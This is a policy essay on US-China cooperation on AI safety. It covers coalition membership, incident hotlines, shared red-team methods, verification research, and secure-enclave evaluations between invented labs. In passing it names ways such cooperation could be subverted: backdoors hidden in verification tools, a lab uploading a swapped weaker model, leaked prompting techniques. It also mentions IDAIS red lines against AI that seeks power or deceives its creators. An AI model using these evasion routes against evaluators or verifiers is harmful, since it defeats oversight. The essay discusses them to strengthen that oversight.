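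Admitting Chinese developers would make existing members less candid, and this drawback is the hardest to see from outside. American developers now warn each other about attackers and weaknesses through the Frontier Model Forum. They compete fiercely, so they presumably hold some things back already. If Moonshot or DeepSeek joined, they would hold back more, and perhaps move their frank conversations to a smaller group. Chinese companies would have their own reasons to say little, since their regulator is already investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. A larger Forum could therefore share less useful information.

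### An invented example with ten developers

To compare these gains and costs using invented numbers, suppose that ten developers, four of them Chinese, each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in any year. Without a coalition, we would expect 0.20 accidents a year, or one every five years. Suppose also that joining a coalition halves a developer's risk.

| Arrangement | Risk per member | Risk per outsider | Expected accidents a year | Share of possible gain forfeited |
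|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | None | 2% | 0.20 | 100% |
| All ten join | 1% | None | 0.10 | 0% |
| Six join | 1% | 2% | 0.14 | 40% |
| Six join and publish findings | 1% | 1.5% | 0.12 | 20% |
| All ten join but share less | 1.33% | None | 0.13 | 33% |

The coalition prevents 0.10 accidents a year with all ten developers as members and 0.06 with six, so leaving out the four Chinese developers loses 40 per cent of the possible gain. The six can halve that loss, to 20 per cent, without admitting the other four if they publish enough to cut the outsiders' risk to 1.5 per cent. Total accidents would then fall to 0.12 a year.

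Admitting the four could also leak dangerous capabilities, which would cause extra accidents. When the six publish their findings, admission prevents a further 0.02 accidents a year, or one every 50 years, so it does more harm than good if leakage causes more than that. If the extra risk falls only on the four newcomers, the limit is a rise of half a percentage point in each one's annual accident risk. If leakage speeds up the race and makes all ten developers less careful, the limit is only 0.2 points each. Without published findings, admission prevents 0.04 accidents a year, and all of these limits double.

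A loss of candour can have the same effect without any leak. If all ten developers join but hold back so much that membership cuts each one's risk by a third instead of a half, the expected number of accidents is about 0.13 a year. That is lower than with a closed coalition of six that publishes nothing, but higher than with one that publishes its findings.

The results also depend on how risky the outsiders are before joining. If the four have a 1 per cent risk because their models are less capable, leaving them out loses 25 per cent of the possible gain when nothing is published. If they have a 3 per cent risk because their safeguards are weaker, the loss is 50 per cent. The capability gap supports the lower risk figure, and the tests of GLM-5.3 support the higher one. Nobody has reliable estimates of these risks or of how much membership would reduce them. Real accidents would also differ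 in severity, and an open-weight model could cause harm long after its developer had improved its practices.

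## Forms of participation short of full membership

A safety coalition can open one activity to Chinese developers while keeping others closed. SEMATECH let foreign firms into its 300 mm wafer project but kept the parent consortium to American firms. Horizon Europe lets an associated partner join a single project without EU funding. Choosing what to open is the hard part, because the same exchange can improve both a rival's safeguards and its products.

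### Sorting safety work by what could leak

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess four areas of research for four risks of cooperating with a rival. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own country. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

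| Area | Main danger | Safer part of the area | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Backdoors and exposure of hardware details | Checking claims whose content both sides already know | Easier |
| Protocols and best practice | States steering standards to their own advantage | Writing down shared knowledge | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Misuse of shared computers, and tampering | General testing software | Harder |
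| Evaluations | Leaks of prompting techniques and sensitive knowledge | Tests for false or biased content | Harder |

Verification and protocols are safer areas for cooperation because they mostly concern things the parties already know. Confirming that a developer trained a model on a stated dataset reveals less than finding out what the dataset was. Evaluations often need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and these techniques have other uses. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in.

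These verdicts are a useful starting point, but the areas are too broad to settle many real cases. An evaluation that checks for biased answers reveals almost nothing, whereas a verification device that monitors AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions. They also deliberately leave out the benefits of cooperation, so an activity can pass all four tests and still not be worth doing.

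Research on nuclear safety gives another reason for caution about verification. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Jeffrey Ding's study of such cases, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. Much verification technology for AI would also be complex, so sharing it may require the same.

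*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by scientists from several regions, builds on Bucknall and colleagues and adds some risk evaluations to the areas where rivals can cooperate with little downside. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests weighing each technique separately. If one made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The rule is sensible, but nobody can yet measure either percentage reliably.

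### Incident warnings

A warning only has to describe what happened, which systems are at risk and how to contain the problem. A hostile recipient could still exploit the flaw before others repaired it, or learn how quickly the sender notices intrusions. It could also send false alarms.

The United States and China agreed on an official incident channel in September 2026, but their older hotlines have a poor record. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Beijing did not answer calls after the 1999 bombing of its Belgrade embassy or the 2001 air collision near Hainan. Calls on the two countries' defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for responding to an AI agent spreading through computer networks. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, used their hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. Faster equipment would fix only part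 of the problem, because Beijing has sometimes chosen not to talk.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want U.S. and Chinese officials to meet regularly so that they develop the habit of communicating before a crisis. Their model is an existing agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures, share routine information, and review incidents afterwards. Industry representatives would sit in the working groups, so warnings would be more likely to reach developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes starting smaller, with "selective sharing" that could include discussing incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

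### The same test, run separately

Two developers can agree on how to conduct a test and then each run it on its own model, so that only the written method and perhaps the scores cross the border. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave. Singer argues that they should not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive information.

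A hostile participant could use a detailed scoring method to train a more dangerous model, or could report false scores. Because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, American developers could often check Chinese scores by repeating the test, but Chinese developers could seldom do the same for American scores.

Something close to this arrangement already exists without a formal agreement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests were converging with American and British ones. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. This is encouraging, but a general resemblance is much weaker evidence than scores from an identical test. Published methods probably explain much of the convergence, so a formal arrangement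 would add most on subjects where developers do not publish.

Testing each other's models goes further, and is difficult even between American companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

### Research on checking promises

Joint research on verification would address one of the main obstacles to binding limits on AI, which is that each side has difficulty checking whether the other complies. The partners might, for example, design a way to show that a training run used no more than an agreed amount of computing power. They would exchange designs and test results, and could develop the method on ordinary equipment before either side applied it to a secret data centre.

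Bucknall and colleagues warn that a hostile partner could hide a flaw in the verification tools and use it to pretend to comply. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce this danger. Inspectors could also learn about a data centre's hardware and security, but this is easier to limit if the parties agree in advance what an inspector may observe. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

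American and Soviet scientists did this kind of research together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped their governments make progress on arms control. There seems to be no comparable US-China project on AI, and most of the methods are immature. But the two governments have a strong reason to develop them jointly, because neither is likely to trust a tool that the other built alone.

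### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists can discuss this without waiting for their governments. The best-known forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior researchers from China, the West and elsewhere. According to IDAIS, the researchers met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, where participants included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

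The Beijing meeting proposed "red lines", including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice, the scientists said developers should have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross these lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They also called for incident reporting and independent research on verification. Bucknall and colleagues cite this call as a reason for including verification in their study.

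Participants in these meetings mostly exchange published findings and opinions, so a hostile participant would gain little technical knowledge. It could still learn which problems worry its rivals and which experts might be worth recruiting. The meetings have produced common positions, but these are only recommendations, and it is hard to show that they changed what any developer did.

These contacts are also becoming harder to maintain. Writing from Tsinghua University, Xiao (2026) says in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet. Xiao proposes meeting online or in third countries, so that people could disagree frankly without risking future travel or their employers' reputations. Researchers still write papers together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the largest source of foreign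 co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author.

### Comparing secret biology tests

Suppose two invented developers, Larkfield in California and Qinghe in Hangzhou, each have 200 private questions that test whether a model knows how to make a dangerous pathogen. They want to know whether their tests agree. Neither will hand over its model or show the other its questions, which would be useful to terrorists and would lose their value as a test if they leaked into a model's training data.

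Two labs can begin by exchanging general information about their tests, such as the categories of risk covered, the format of the questions and the rules for grading answers. This may show that one test covers only viruses, but it will not show whether the tests give the same verdict on the same model. To find that out, each lab has to put its questions to the other's model, and doing so through the developer's ordinary service would expose the questions to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that the problem is general and that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

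Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, offer a way round this. It uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. For Larkfield and Qinghe, it would work as follows:

1. One lab rents the machine and starts it. This gives the lab the power to switch the machine off, but no other privilege.
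2. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software on the machine. Both labs check that it matches the code they agreed to run.
3. Each lab uploads its model, questions and code through an encrypted connection. It can hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
4. Both labs approve the test. The machine runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

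Suppose the labs agree to release only four total scores.

| | Larkfield's model | Qinghe's model |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's questions | 70% | 55% |
| Qinghe's questions | 50% | 60% |

The labs now know that their tests rank the two models' danger differently, but they don't know why. Each model may do better in the language its developer uses most, or a lab may have accidentally trained its model on its own test questions. Scores for each subject would help explain the difference. They would also show each lab which subjects the other's model is strongest in and which subjects the other lab considers most dangerous.

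The technology works on a small scale. In 2024 Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute tested an earlier version, with an old public model, GPT-2, and a public set of biology questions standing in for their secrets. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the test ran in under two hours and that Anthropic could see the institute's test code but not its questions. In 2026 Trask and colleagues used real secrets, running Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts. The prompts covered biological weapons and other hazards, and no model had processed them before.

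Both pilots involved organisations from friendly countries, and their method would be much harder to use between Larkfield and Qinghe. The method protects secrets only if the chip maker and the cloud company do not collude. In the 2026 pilot, Google supplied the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and checked the digital fingerprint. Some of Google's code was closed to inspection. AVERI, the American non-profit that ran the evaluation, accepted this, but Qinghe probably would not. The chips came from Intel and Nvidia, so Qinghe would also have to trust that no American company would help the US government read the questions. Larkfield would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Renting the machine in Singapore would not help much, because the chip maker would still be American or Chinese.

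The model's answers can also reveal sensitive information. AVERI's staff read and graded Gemini's responses, which was reasonable for an independent evaluator. But if Larkfield's staff read 200 answers from Qinghe's model, they might learn dangerous biology and something about how the model works. The labs could use multiple-choice questions or grade answers automatically inside the enclave, but they would then find it harder to spot grading mistakes.

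Either lab could cheat by uploading a weaker model than the one it uses. Beers and Toner list a check against swapped models as a possible future feature. Even with an honest upload, a low score does not prove a model is safe, because better prompting might bring out knowledge that the test missed. The same limit applies to zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a test result mathematically without revealing the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that they can't prove a dangerous ability is absent, and that they still require a great deal of computation for large biological models.

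A simpler option, described in *TRUCE* (2024), is to give both models and both sets of questions to a third party. This avoids depending on special chips but requires both labs to trust the same institution with all of this material. Either option would require extensive legal agreements and code review. Trask and colleagues found that these, rather than computing costs, were now the main obstacle, even though their partners were not on opposite sides of an export-control dispute.

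### Whether narrow cooperation is enough

American and Chinese proposals have much in common. Under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", each country would improve its own safeguards for its own reasons, and the two would exchange testing methods and warnings. Xiao proposes a regular technical working group, emergency contacts between agencies, and voluntary lists of cyber activities that neither side should use AI for. ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) also argues that joint research and incident reporting do not require shared laws.

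They disagree more about the politics around the talks. Singer and Sheehan both reject any deal in which Washington loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Xiao does not ask for one, but says talks would go better if neither side imposed new sanctions or technology restrictions just before them. American officials may see even that restraint as a concession.

Critics think these measures are too modest. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to discuss how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Jeffrey Prescott complained in a Carnegie commentary that a Trump-Xi summit had put "ceremony over action". On this view, small agreements can do harm because they let leaders cite a hotline or a workshop as proof that they are managing the danger while their companies keep racing.

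Sheehan concedes that parallel safety work might not be enough, but he thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and that a modest start could lay a firmer foundation than unrealistically high goals. He thinks talks can slow the race a little, because without information each government will assume that the other is ignoring safety. Experts who meet can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, without having to believe the other side's promises.

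The reply is persuasive about testing methods and warnings, which are useful even if the race does not slow, but less so about dialogues that end in another statement of principles. The best answer to the critics is verification research, because governments could not enforce an agreement on pacing without it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which favours far stricter limits than Sheehan does, also makes verification research one of the first steps.
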